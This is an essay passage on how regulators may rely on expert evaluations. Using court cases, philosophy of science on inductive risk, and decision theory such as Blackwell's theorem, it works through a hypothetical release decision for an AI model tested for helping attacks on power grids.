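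The government can sometimes avoid this rule lawfully by changing who makes the decision. Since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), officials have generally been able to take decisions in a minister's name. If the engineer who read Birch's report had authority to decide on the release, the engineer's knowledge would be what mattered. Hughes left a related question open in 1936. If the Secretary had assigned the case to the Assistant Secretary, who had then heard the argument and made the order himself, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the decision. In England, the government can have the person who knows the facts decide, unless the statute reserves the decision for the minister, but it cannot treat that person's knowledge as the minister's when the minister decides.

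### The Net Zero Strategy cases

Two cases about climate policy show how much a briefing may have to contain. The Climate Change Act 2008 commits the United Kingdom to net zero emissions by 2050. Until then, the government sets a limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. Section 13 requires the responsible minister to prepare proposals and policies that the minister considers will enable the country to meet these budgets. The government published its Net Zero Strategy in October 2021. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged it, and Mr Justice Holgate gave judgment in the High Court in July 2022.

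Officials had estimated that the policies they could quantify would achieve about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037. They judged that other, unquantified policies would make up the rest. The minister's briefing described the projected effect of the policies as a whole, but it did not show how much each policy would contribute or how the unquantified ones would close the gap.

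Holgate accepted that the quantified cuts could fall 5 percent short, because the Act does not require them to add up to 100 percent and a minister can rely partly on judgement. But the judgement had to be the minister's own. Some policies were riskier than others, and without separate figures the minister couldn't tell how much of the total depended on the risky ones. He therefore had no rational way to decide how much weight to give his officials' prediction. The officials were satisfied with the analysis, but under the *Health Stores* case their knowledge did not count as the minister's.

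Two hypothetical plans each add up to 95 percent of the necessary cuts. In the first, 19 policies contribute 5 points each. In the second, one policy contributes 50 points and nine others contribute 5 each. If one policy fails, the first plan's total drops to 90, but the second's drops to 45 if the failed policy is the large one. A minister who saw only the total would think the plans equally good.

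Holgate also found that the government's report to Parliament left out information the Act required, and he ordered a new one. The government published its Carbon Budget Delivery Plan in March 2023, this time with estimates for individual policies. The quantified cuts now came to 97 percent of those needed for the sixth budget. The three organisations sued again, and Mr Justice Sheldon ruled against the government in May 2024.

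The second case was about the risk that policies would not work as planned. Sheldon found that the minister had made a factual mistake by assuming that the government would deliver every policy in full, when officials knew that many carried risks. The briefing described risks, but the minister could not tell from it which policies might fail completely or achieve only part of their expected cuts. With so little margin, even small failures could mean missing the budget. Sheldon held that the minister did not have enough information to conclude rationally that the plan would enable the country to meet the budget. The government published a replacement plan in October 2025.

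After the first case, the minister had to know how much each policy would contribute, and after the second, how likely it was to fall short. Neither judge expected the minister to understand how officials modelled emissions. An overall pass from an evaluator can hide the same two things. Suppose a model passed mainly because the developer's filter blocked the evaluator's requests for attack tools. The minister would need to know how much of the result depended on the filter and how likely attackers were to get past it.

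The two judgments interpret one Act, which makes the minister personally responsible for a prediction over many years, so they do not set a rule for every decision. A statute that gave the minister a simpler question to decide might require a much simpler briefing. If the minister's papers must contain every material fact, officials who fear a lawsuit may also add pages until nobody can find the important facts. The *Health Stores* case gives them some protection, because it lets them leave out whatever the minister is not bound to consider, but they have to guess where a judge will draw that line.

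### Checking an opinion without repeating the science

The European Union's judges have focused on the expert opinion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a drug company challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related medicines useless. But the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that evidence from Denmark did not show an immediate risk to public health.

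The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It treated the committee as an adviser, much as Lackey treats experts, because scientists have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. The officials had to ask the committee the right factual questions and then assess how much its opinion proved by checking that its reasoning was "full, consistent and relevant". If they departed from the opinion, they had to explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's.

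The last requirement prevents officials from overruling scientists on a hunch. The Council's side satisfied the judges by relying on both the committee's own analysis and reports from other expert bodies. A regulator with no scientists of its own could accept an evaluator's pass after checking the reasoning, but would need other experts to reject it on technical grounds.

The same court decided *Artegodan v Commission* two months later. The European Commission had ordered member states to withdraw their authorisations for several appetite suppressants related to amphetamines. It relied on a committee of medicines experts that had accepted the drugs in 1996 but opposed them in 1999. The judges asked whether the committee's opinion gave reasons, and whether there was a comprehensible link between its scientific findings and its conclusions. They would not reassess the medical questions themselves.

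The Commission lost, mainly because it had no power to order the withdrawal. The judges added that the decision would have failed anyway, because no new scientific data explained the committee's change of mind. The committee had applied a stricter standard of long-term effectiveness, though the evidence about the drugs was essentially the same. The EU's highest court dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2003 on the question of power alone and did not rule on the second reason.

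An official with no medical training could have noticed this flaw, because the committee had reached two opposite conclusions and the official only had to ask what had changed. The same check would work for AI evaluations. If Birch failed a model in March and passed the same version in June, the regulator should ask whether the model had done better in a new test or Birch had lowered the pass mark. But the check can miss an opinion that is clear, consistent and wrong. A well-reasoned report on Birch's practice break-ins would pass even if the practice grid was nothing like a real one, unless the regulator also asked whether the reasoning was relevant to its own decision.

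### How far the four systems agree

The table sets out what the cases require when an official relies on technical advice.

| Legal system | Whose knowledge counts | What they must know or be able to show | What they can leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The officer who decides, in trial-like proceedings; otherwise mainly the agency | How the evidence supports the choice, including serious uncertainties and obvious alternatives | Sifting the evidence and making technical predictions |
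| Australia | The minister, if the minister decides | Every material fact that the statute requires the minister to consider | Reading the original papers, if the summary is full and accurate |
| England | The minister, or an official with authority to decide | Enough to answer the statute's question; for carbon budgets, each policy's contribution and its risks | Calculations, modelling and immaterial detail |
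| European Union | The institution that decides | That the expert opinion is reasoned and links its findings to its conclusion | The scientific assessment itself |

The four systems share a limited standard. All of them let officials rely on other people's scientific work without repeating it. But if the law makes a release depend on how dangerous the model is, a pass result alone is unlikely to be enough in any of them. Someone with the power to decide must be able to connect the evidence to the legal question.

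Legal systems differ on who must know about the crashes. In England and Australia, the minister who signed the one-page note would probably have acted unlawfully if the crashes were material, even if the engineer understood them well. An American judge would be less interested in what the minister had read. The agency could defend the release if its published reasons discussed the crashes and explained why the pass still counted, but would struggle to do so if they ignored the crashes. A European judge would start with Birch's report and look for an explanation of how a test with so many crashes supported the conclusion that the model was safe.

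The legal standard is also lower than the standard for justified belief. Judges mostly examine documents, because they have no good way to find out what an official understood, and American judges usually refuse to try. A court will often uphold a minister's decision if the briefing was excellent, even if the minister signed it without understanding it.

A department that wanted its decision upheld in all four systems would put the same facts in the minister's briefing and in the published reasons. In the release case, these would include the crashes in Birch's test, Ashdown's alarm, what neither laboratory tested, and the option of a limited release. The minister could read them in a few minutes and then refuse to sign until somebody had repaired the software and rerun Birch's test.

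## Which choices inside a test belong to the regulator?

Judges let officials leave scientific work to experts, as long as the officials make the decision themselves. This assumes that an evaluator can finish the scientific work without deciding anything on the regulator's behalf. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers of science have argued about whether that is possible.

### How sure is sure enough?

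Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements as part of science itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Others had already argued that science involves value judgements, because scientists choose which problems to study and have ordinary human prejudices. Rudner thought these arguments weak, because a critic could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that a good scientist keeps prejudice out of it.

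Rudner compares two factory tests, one checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and the other checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. We would demand much more evidence about the drug, but we can't work out how much more from chemistry and statistics. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required that their first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought it was high enough.

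The same problem arises in the release case. Suppose a harmless model succeeds in 5 percent of practice break-ins, no better than the tools attackers already have, and a dangerous one succeeds in 15 percent. Ashdown gives the model 40 attempts. By chance, a harmless model can succeed several times and a dangerous one only a few, so Ashdown needs a rule for when to raise an alarm.

| Ashdown raises an alarm at | Harmless models that set it off | Dangerous models it misses |
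|---|---|---|
| 3 or more break-ins | 32% | 5% |
| 4 or more break-ins | 14% | 13% |
| 5 or more break-ins | 5% | 26% |

Many researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm by convention, though Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's concession that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. If Ashdown followed the convention, it would wait for five break-ins before raising an alarm and would pass about one dangerous model in four. The model in the release case broke in three times, so Ashdown's alarm would become a pass, although neither the model nor its performance had changed. To choose between the rows, Ashdown has to decide how much worse a blackout is than a delay.

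### Could the evaluator just report a probability?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He imagines that a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and found no live virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is clean might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. If the scientist just declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict can't suit both. Always applying the strictest standard would not help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

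A single pass mark for an AI model causes the same difficulty. A regulator might reasonably let a few hospitals use a model on a closed network but refuse to allow public downloads, and a result of "passed" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability has the reported value. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

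If Ashdown's staff think the chance of danger is between 10 and 40 percent, they must decide whether to report the range or a single figure, and how long to spend narrowing the range. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that policy advisers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results.

Jeffrey's advice is still good, within limits. A regulator that knows the model broke in three times out of 40, and has the table of error rates, can choose a row for itself, which it couldn't do if it were told only "alarm" or "pass".

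### Values in the data

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error long before they have a result to report. Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours. A pathologist re-examined slides of the female rats' livers for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three readings of the same slides gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists couldn't agree among themselves and took a majority vote.

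A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which may harm the public, while treating them all as cancer will tend to make it look more dangerous, which may cost industry money through unnecessary rules. Scientists can often reduce this problem by hiding which animals received the chemical, so that mistakes are spread evenly across dosed and undosed animals. That didn't work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers of the rats that had most of the doubtful growths. Douglas reports that the 1990 reading led Maine to relax its regulation.

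The scientists also had to interpret the results. Rats on the lowest dose had no clear increase in tumours, and some toxicologists inferred that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. Others replied that a study with 50 rats at each dose could not detect one extra cancer per 100 animals, a rate that would mean many cancers in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that did not, such as the United States.

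If the regulators had asked only for a probability of harm, they would have received a figure that already depended on these choices. Ashdown's count depends on a similar choice. Suppose that, besides its three clear break-ins, the model got into the practice network four times without reaching the controls. Ashdown can report three successes or seven, depending on whether it counts entry to the network alone as a success.

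Douglas thinks values help decide which risks of error to accept but can't replace evidence, since wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Values matter little when scientists are practically certain, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the field.

### Reporting it both ways

The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks that scientists can avoid such choices by hedging, which means qualifying a claim until nobody could seriously doubt it. They can report a range, give the results of several models, or state what follows from an assumption without endorsing it. Betz defends the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings, because he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals rather than a handful of experts. On his view, the pathologists could have given the number of tumours under each way of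 classifying the doubtful growths.

*To Hedge or Not to Hedge* objects that very few useful claims can be as certain as "coal burns", one of Betz's own benchmarks. A forecast that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century is safe but useless for climate planning. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, likewise argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. An evaluator could always weaken its conclusion to "the model may or may not help attackers", but that would tell a regulator nothing new.

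Hedging can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make science free of values. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* defends it as a way of giving the public reasons that people with different values can assess. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers state social values as separate premises without committing to those values. Ashdown could write that the model succeeded seven times in 40 if half-finished break-ins count, and three times if they don't. This is precise and useful, and it leaves the choice to the regulator. But if Ashdown made ten doubtful choices with two options each, there would be 1,024 combinations, and Ashdown would have to decide which ones to report.

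According to the philosopher Matthew Brown, most specialists reject the value-free ideal, though they haven't fully settled the question. A regulator doesn't need to wait for them to settle it, because Betz and Douglas would both object to an evaluator that chose one way of counting and didn't disclose the other.

### What "no significant risk" decides

In the release case, at least six choices depend on values:

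- Which harm to test for. An evaluator that spends its time on power grids has less time for hospitals or water supplies.
- Which attackers to imagine. Someone must decide whether the country should guard against amateurs, well-funded groups or both.
- What counts as a significant increase in danger. The figure of 15 percent in the example could have been 8 or 30.
- Which error to avoid. Each row of the table favours either the people who fear a blackout or the people who want the model.
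- How to count doubtful results, such as the four half-finished break-ins.
- When to stop testing. With 200 attempts and an alarm at 18 break-ins, both error rates in the example would fall below 2 percent, but more testing takes money and time. The rat studies had the same problem, as a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

Other choices involve hardly any value judgments. They include how to connect the model to its tools, how to store the logs, and how to calculate the error rates once someone has chosen the alarm rule. An evaluator can get these badly wrong, and people may be harmed as a result, but the right answers don't depend on how bad anyone thinks a blackout would be.

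An evaluator that reports "no significant risk" has settled most of the six choices without mentioning them. The word "significant" makes this hard to notice. A statistician calls a result not significant when luck could easily explain it, but most other people take "no significant risk" to mean that any risk is too small to matter. Under the 5 percent convention, three break-ins in 40 attempts are not statistically significant, yet a model that really succeeded at that rate would break in 50 percent more often than the existing tools.

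If the evaluator means that the risk is too small to matter, it has judged how much extra danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. The law gave that judgement to the regulator. A regulator that approves the model by copying the evaluator's verdict has let the evaluator make the decision.

Government agencies often try to prevent this by leaving risk assessment to scientists and risk management to officials. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) calls the value-freedom of risk assessment a façade. It adds that people with enough money and a stake in the outcome can nearly always find a qualified expert to defend a different method. A developer that disliked Ashdown's alarm would hire someone to argue that half-finished break-ins should not count, rather than argue that blackouts don't matter. A regulator that took this for a purely technical dispute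 might leave it to the experts.

### What the regulator owes the public

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to political arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to people whose decisions they cannot influence. She thinks such citizens do not govern themselves, even if the decisions are good. Citizens can leave a great deal to officials without deferring blindly if they have effective ways to challenge what the officials do. But if a regulator defers to an evaluator without knowing what the evaluator chose, citizens cannot learn about those choices by questioning the regulator. Lafont's objection applies much more strongly to deference about which error to avoid than to deference about software, because a choice such as how to store logs does not affect whether citizens govern themselves.

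Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, has proposed ways for the public to examine expert advice. One is a science court, in which experts argue for rival positions before a jury of citizens. In *Beyond transparency*, which is about government algorithms, she asks officials to justify in public a system's purpose, the objective its designers gave it, and its effects on different groups. She also asks them to explain which kinds of error they preferred to others.

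One of Pamuk's cases is the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades when the pandemic cancelled the exams. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. People could see how those aims led to the results, and they protested. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department both resigned. Pamuk notes that the algorithm had not broken any law, so a court might have found nothing wrong with it.

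She contrasts this with an algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which child abuse reports to investigate. The county shared much of its data and methods and invited outside studies. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, but officials never explained their aims and trade-offs in a public forum that the affected families could use.

In the release case, a regulator following Pamuk's approach would explain why it was worried about power grids, which attackers it had in mind, and why it wanted an alarm at three break-ins rather than five. A hospital manager who knows nothing about computer networks could disagree with any of these choices.

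### What demanding explanations can cost

Nguyen warned that experts may invent reasons for the public, but he thinks demands for explanation can do worse damage by changing what experts do. Many good reasons in a specialised field make sense only to people with long training, so experts under scrutiny may stop acting on them. Charity Navigator, an organisation that rates charities for donors, long judged them mainly by how little they spent on running costs. Donors could easily understand this measure, but it pushed charities to employ too few people to do their work well. The US State Department judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing.

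The same could happen to AI evaluators. An experienced tester may notice in the logs that a model nearly broke in, and want to spend the next day on that weakness. But if the tester has to justify each day's work to officials who understand only the number of break-ins, running another forty standard attempts is easier to defend. The test would then be worse, even though the report would be clearer.

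Nguyen accepts that some scrutiny is worth its drawbacks, and he thinks scrutiny by other experts distorts less than scrutiny by the public. Engineers on the regulator's staff could therefore ask the tester about the near miss without requiring a numerical answer. He also accepts outside scrutiny of experts whose knowledge doesn't cover the values at stake. His example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its developers had to choose whether to use information about income and social background, which can make predictions more accurate but may lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Experts in machine learning are not experts in fairness, so Nguyen thinks outsiders have good reason to examine that choice.

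AI evaluators are in a similar position, since their expertise does not cover how to weigh blackouts against delay. Pamuk's demand for public reasons applies mainly to choices that Nguyen's exception covers, so the two disagree less about evaluations than one might expect. But Nguyen adds that experts sometimes understand better than the public which goals are worth pursuing. An evaluator may know of a harm that the regulator has never considered, so the regulator should ask evaluators for suggestions before deciding what the test will cover.

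### Can the regulator leave the method alone?

Douglas's rat liver example shows that value choices are hard to separate from method, so a regulator can't simply understand the value choices and leave the method to the evaluator. Reading a slide is part of the method, and nobody could have listed all the doubtful growths in advance. The limits on dioxin depended partly on how the pathologists classified those growths, and a regulator that asked them only about their aims would have learned nothing about that.

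The regulator can instead ask whether another reasonable choice would have changed the finding. If Ashdown raises an alarm at three break-ins, it will do so whether or not the half-finished ones count, so the regulator can ignore the question. If the threshold is five, the model passes with three break-ins but fails if the half-finished ones bring the total to seven. The regulator then needs to know what an attacker could do after a half-finished break-in and decide whether that is bad enough to count. It can do this without learning how Ashdown's software marks the attempts.

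This approach depends on the evaluator noticing its own choices and reporting them. A pathologist who has classified a certain kind of growth the same way for 20 years may no longer think of that classification as a choice. Small choices can also add up. Allowing two hours instead of three, ignoring half-finished break-ins and stopping after 40 attempts might each make little difference, but all three make a pass more likely. The regulator therefore needs a technically trained person who does not work for the evaluator to check the method for choices the report leaves out.

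The regulator should also give the evaluator instructions before the test begins. It can name the harm and attackers it is worried about, say how many dangerous models it would tolerate missing, and ask for doubtful results to be reported both ways, counted as successes and as failures. Without instructions, Ashdown will have to decide for itself how to count the four half-finished break-ins before it can finish its report.

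## Which summaries keep the information a decision needs?

Even an evaluator that follows the regulator's instructions exactly will send a summary, because nobody at the agency has time to read every log. The decision determines how much the summary can leave out. Invented numbers for the release case show what the regulator loses with each omission.

### When a pass is enough

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 100, in whatever unit the regulator uses to compare harms, and delaying a harmless one costs 5. These figures are the regulator's to set, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it costs 100p on average and delaying it costs 5(1 − p). Release is better if

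100p < 5(1 − p), or p < 5/105 ≈ 4.8%.

Suppose 10 percent of models like this one are dangerous. This prior, the probability of danger before anyone runs a test, is above the decision threshold, the level at which the regulator should delay. The evaluator's test passes 95 percent of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless, and the value of a pass depends on how many of the 100 dangerous models also pass.

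| | Miss rate 30% | Miss rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 | 60 |
| Harmless models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Better action | Release | Delay |

The regulator reads "passed" in both cases. If it releases the model after the weaker test, the average loss is 6.6, compared with 4.7 if it delays the release.

The regulator doesn't need to know the exact miss rate to choose between the two actions. They are equally good when the miss rate is about 43 percent, so it is enough for an evaluator to say that the rate is between 20 and 35 percent.

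If the loss from a dangerous release is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 5/1,005, or about 0.5 percent, and neither pass is good enough. The miss rate would have to be below about 4.3 percent. A regulator that accepts a test for one model and rejects it for another may therefore be consistent.

### Verdicts and counts

Ashdown could replace its verdict with a count of how many of the model's 40 attempts succeeded. As before, a harmless model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts and a dangerous one in 15 percent. With the same 10 percent prior that the model is dangerous, each count leads to a different probability of danger.

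| Break-ins in 40 attempts | Chance of danger | If a dangerous release costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Release | Release |
| 1 | 0.4% | Release | Release |
| 2 | 1.4% | Release | Delay |
| 3 | 4.7% | Release | Delay |
| 4 | 14% | Delay | Delay |
| 5 | 36% | Delay | Delay |

If Ashdown followed the 5 percent convention, it would pass every model with four break-ins or fewer. On average, those models have a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, so a regulator told only "passed" would release them all. But the models with exactly four break-ins have a 14 percent chance, and a regulator that saw the counts would delay them. On these numbers, delaying them would save about 0.9 per model tested.

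A one-word summary would be enough for the regulator with the lower cost if Ashdown drew the line between three and four break-ins. The regulator with the higher cost would need the line between one and two. A summary that works for both needs three categories, and one that works for every possible threshold has to give the number of break-ins.

The model in the release case broke in three times, a result that barely favors release. If 11 percent of such models were dangerous instead of 10 percent, the chance that this one is dangerous would be 5.2 percent, and the regulator should delay. How close the decision is is also worth reporting, and neither "alarm" nor "passed" conveys it.

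Statisticians call the count a sufficient statistic, which means that once someone knows it, the rest of the data has nothing more to tell them about the question. In symbols,

P(full record | count, dangerous) = P(full record | count, harmless).

A dangerous model is more likely than a harmless one to break in three times. But if a model has broken in three times, the successes are as likely to fall on attempts 2, 9 and 31 as on any other three, whether or not the model is dangerous. Once a regulator has the count, knowing which attempts succeeded therefore doesn't help to judge whether the model is dangerous. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) lists the rationality of summarising data in this way among Blackwell's three main contributions.

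The count is sufficient only if the 40 attempts are alike. If ten of them used a close copy of a real control system and all three break-ins came from those ten, the total would leave out the most important fact in the record.

A report can be shorter still without losing anything the decision needs. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) shows that any experiment is equivalent to one that reports only how probable its result makes each possibility, assuming they started out equally probable. With two possibilities, the report can simply give the ratio of how often each would produce the result. Exactly three break-ins would happen with about 8 percent of dangerous models and 19 percent of harmless ones, a ratio of 0.44. Using that ratio, a regulator with a prior of 10 percent that the model is dangerous would lower it to 4.7 percent, and one with a prior of 30 percent would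 lower it to 16 percent.

An evaluator who follows Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities also needs to state the prior, because a figure such as "4.7 percent" depends on it. A regulator whose own prior was 30 percent could not use the figure without knowing the evaluator's prior.

### Blackwell's theorem

The same paper, together with later work, settles when one report is better than another for everybody. Let θ stand for the truth about the model, R for the full report and S for the summary. S is a degraded version of R, or a garbling, if

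P(S = s | θ) = Σᵣ g(s | r) · P(R = r | θ),

where g(s | r) is the probability that someone holding report r writes summary s. The important condition is that g does not depend on θ. Whoever writes the summary works from the report alone and has no separate access to the truth.

Blackwell's theorem states that a summary S is a garbling of the full report R if and only if a decision-maker with R can do at least as well as one with S in every decision, whatever the prior, the available actions and the value of their outcomes. One direction is easy to see. If S is a garbling of R, a regulator with the full report can write the summary itself and then do whatever a reader of the summary would have done, so it can always do at least as well and sometimes better.

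The other half is more surprising. If one report is at least as good as another for every decision, then someone could have produced the second by degrading the first. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possibilities, such as dangerous and harmless, and did not know whether it held in general. Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) gives shorter proofs and a general version of the data processing inequality, the related result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

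The theorem leaves many pairs of reports unranked, because each may be better for some decision. Blackwell's rule for pass/fail tests is that one test is better for everybody only if its pass lowers the probability of danger at least as much as the other's, and its alarm raises that probability at least as much. The test with a miss rate of 30 percent beats the one with 60 percent on both counts. Ashdown has two possible alarm rules for which neither beats the other on both counts.

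| Ashdown raises an alarm at | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more break-ins | 0.8% | 25% |
| 5 or more break-ins | 3.0% | 63% |

A regulator with a threshold of 1 percent needs the stricter rule, because only a pass under that rule is strong enough evidence to justify a release. A regulator with a threshold of 40 percent would release the model without any test, and only a failure under the second rule could change its decision. Reporting the count serves both regulators, because each can work out the verdict it needs, whereas neither verdict alone would serve both.

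With three possibilities, it is rarer for one test to be better than another for every decision. Blackwell describes a test that is never positive in the first case, positive half the time in the second, and always positive in the third. It is not better for every decision than some tests that are close to tossing a coin, even though it looks excellent. Suppose the three cases are harmless, moderately dangerous and very dangerous models, and the regulator wants to pick out the moderate ones for release to a few hospitals. If the two extremes are equally likely, a positive result is as common among them, taken together, as among the moderate models, so the test is useless for this purpose.

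A summary may sometimes serve a regulator better than the full report, because two of the theorem's assumptions can fail. First, the theorem assumes that the reader makes perfect use of everything in the report, but a minister with only an hour may do better with two good pages. Second, it assumes that the summary's author adds nothing. A tester who has seen fifty models fail may write that this one failed in an unusual way, and if that judgement draws on experience outside the report, the summary contains information that the report does not.

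### What to ask next

A regulator that receives an inadequate summary can ask questions, but the evaluator's time is limited and some questions are useless. Decision theorists value a question by comparing the average loss from deciding now with the average loss from deciding after hearing the answer. The difference, called the value of information, is zero if no possible answer would change the decision.

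Suppose the regulator knows that the model passed but not whether the test's miss rate is 30 or 60 percent, and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of danger is then 5 percent, slightly above the threshold of 4.8 percent, so the regulator should delay, with an average loss of 4.75. If it asks for the miss rate first, about half the time the answer will be 30 percent and it will release the model, with an average loss of 3.39. Otherwise the answer will be 60 percent and it will delay, with an average loss of 4.67. Asking therefore lowers the overall average loss from 4.75 to 4.04, a reduction of about 0.7, or roughly a seventh of the loss from delaying a harmless model. That reduction easily justifies a phone call, but perhaps not a month of further testing.

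If a dangerous release would cause a loss of 1,000, the same question is worth nothing, because the regulator would delay whatever the answer. A question about the test software's programming language is worth nothing at either level of loss, unless the answer could reveal a fault.

However, judging questions one at a time can mislead a regulator. At the higher cost, a single pass from a test with a 30 percent miss rate never justifies a release, so a regulator that considered only the next test would not order it. Yet passes from three such tests with independent errors would reduce the chance of danger to 0.35 percent, which is below the 0.5 percent threshold. The regulator therefore has to value the whole plan of tests. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick worked on this problem in 1949, and Parmigiani credits them with the general structure for learning from information that arrives in stages.

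### Inferences without their evidence

Several people have usually handled a summary before a minister reads it. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for cases where people draw inferences from evidence and "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself, are then communicated". *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) retells March and Simon's example, in which someone turns completed questionnaires into statistical tables and passes on only the tables. The recipient can check whether the tables are consistent with one another but, as March and Simon point out, must otherwise rely on confidence in the source and knowledge of its biases.

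Summaries can lose information that a decision needs even when everyone who writes them is careful and honest. Suppose Birch made 39 attempts to break in and its software crashed in 13 of them. The tester records no break-ins, 26 completed attempts and 13 crashes. The team leader thinks 26 attempts are plenty and writes "no break-ins in 39 attempts". The laboratory's director writes "passed", and an official at the department writes "safe to release".

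If Birch's practice grid is as hard as Ashdown's and the prior is again 10 percent, the team leader's version implies a 0.14 percent chance of danger and the tester's implies 0.61 percent. This difference doesn't affect the decision if the threshold is 4.8 percent, but it reverses the decision if the threshold is 0.5 percent. The team leader judged that the crashes didn't matter without knowing which threshold the regulator would use, and nobody further up could see that anyone had made a judgement.

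If nobody absorbed uncertainty, the minister would receive all 39 logs, so the practice has to continue in some form. The easiest way to limit its damage is for each person to pass on the numbers behind an inference along with the inference itself. "No break-ins in 26 completed attempts; 13 more crashed" is hardly longer than the team leader's version, and it lets a reader with a stricter threshold object.

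Absorbing one uncertainty can also create another. Hansen and Borch drew on interviews with 182 people in finance, 45 of whom used machine learning for investment, trading or managing risk. They argue that the models reduce uncertainty about markets but leave firms unsure how the models reach their predictions. Similarly, an evaluator that uses an AI model to mark practice break-ins gets a definite count from messy logs, but the regulator then has to ask how often the marking is wrong.

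### An adviser who wants something else

So far everyone in the chain has been trying to help. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed adviser whose interests differ from the decision-maker's. The adviser's message costs nothing to send, and the decision-maker cannot verify it. In the model, the adviser in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof and confirms the theorem.

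Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the regulator wants the strictness of its conditions to equal the risk. The evaluator hopes for more work from the developer, so it wants the conditions to be 0.1 less strict than the regulator does. If the regulator believed exact figures, an evaluator that found a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5. The regulator would learn to add 0.1 to every report, the evaluator would then subtract more, and soon the regulator could not infer the risk from the figures.

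Two rough messages can still be credible. Let "low" mean a risk below 0.7 and "high" a risk above it. The regulator sets conditions suited to the average risk in the reported interval, 0.35 or 0.85. An evaluator that has found a risk of 0.75 would like conditions suited to a risk of 0.65. Saying "high" leads to conditions 0.20 above that and saying "low" to conditions 0.30 below it, so the evaluator tells the truth. It would like to understate the risk slightly, but saying "low" would understate it too much.

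In this example, the evaluator can credibly use n different messages only if

2n(n − 1)b < 1,

where b is the gap between what the two sides want. A gap of 0.1 allows two messages, 0.05 allows three and 0.01 allows seven. With a gap of 0.25 or more, the evaluator can't credibly communicate anything. A regulator that demands a risk score to two decimal places from an evaluator with a large stake in the answer will get the decimals, but no more information than "low" or "high" would have given it.

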